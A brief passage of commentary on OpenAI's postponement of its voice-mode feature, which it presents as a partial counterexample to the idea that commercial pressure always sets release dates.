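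The voice-mode delay is a partial counterexample to the idea that commercial pressure always decides release dates. Postponing the feature was embarrassing for OpenAI, which had already shown it to the public and promised it to paying customers, but the company still took another month. It might not have waited as long if its servers had been ready.
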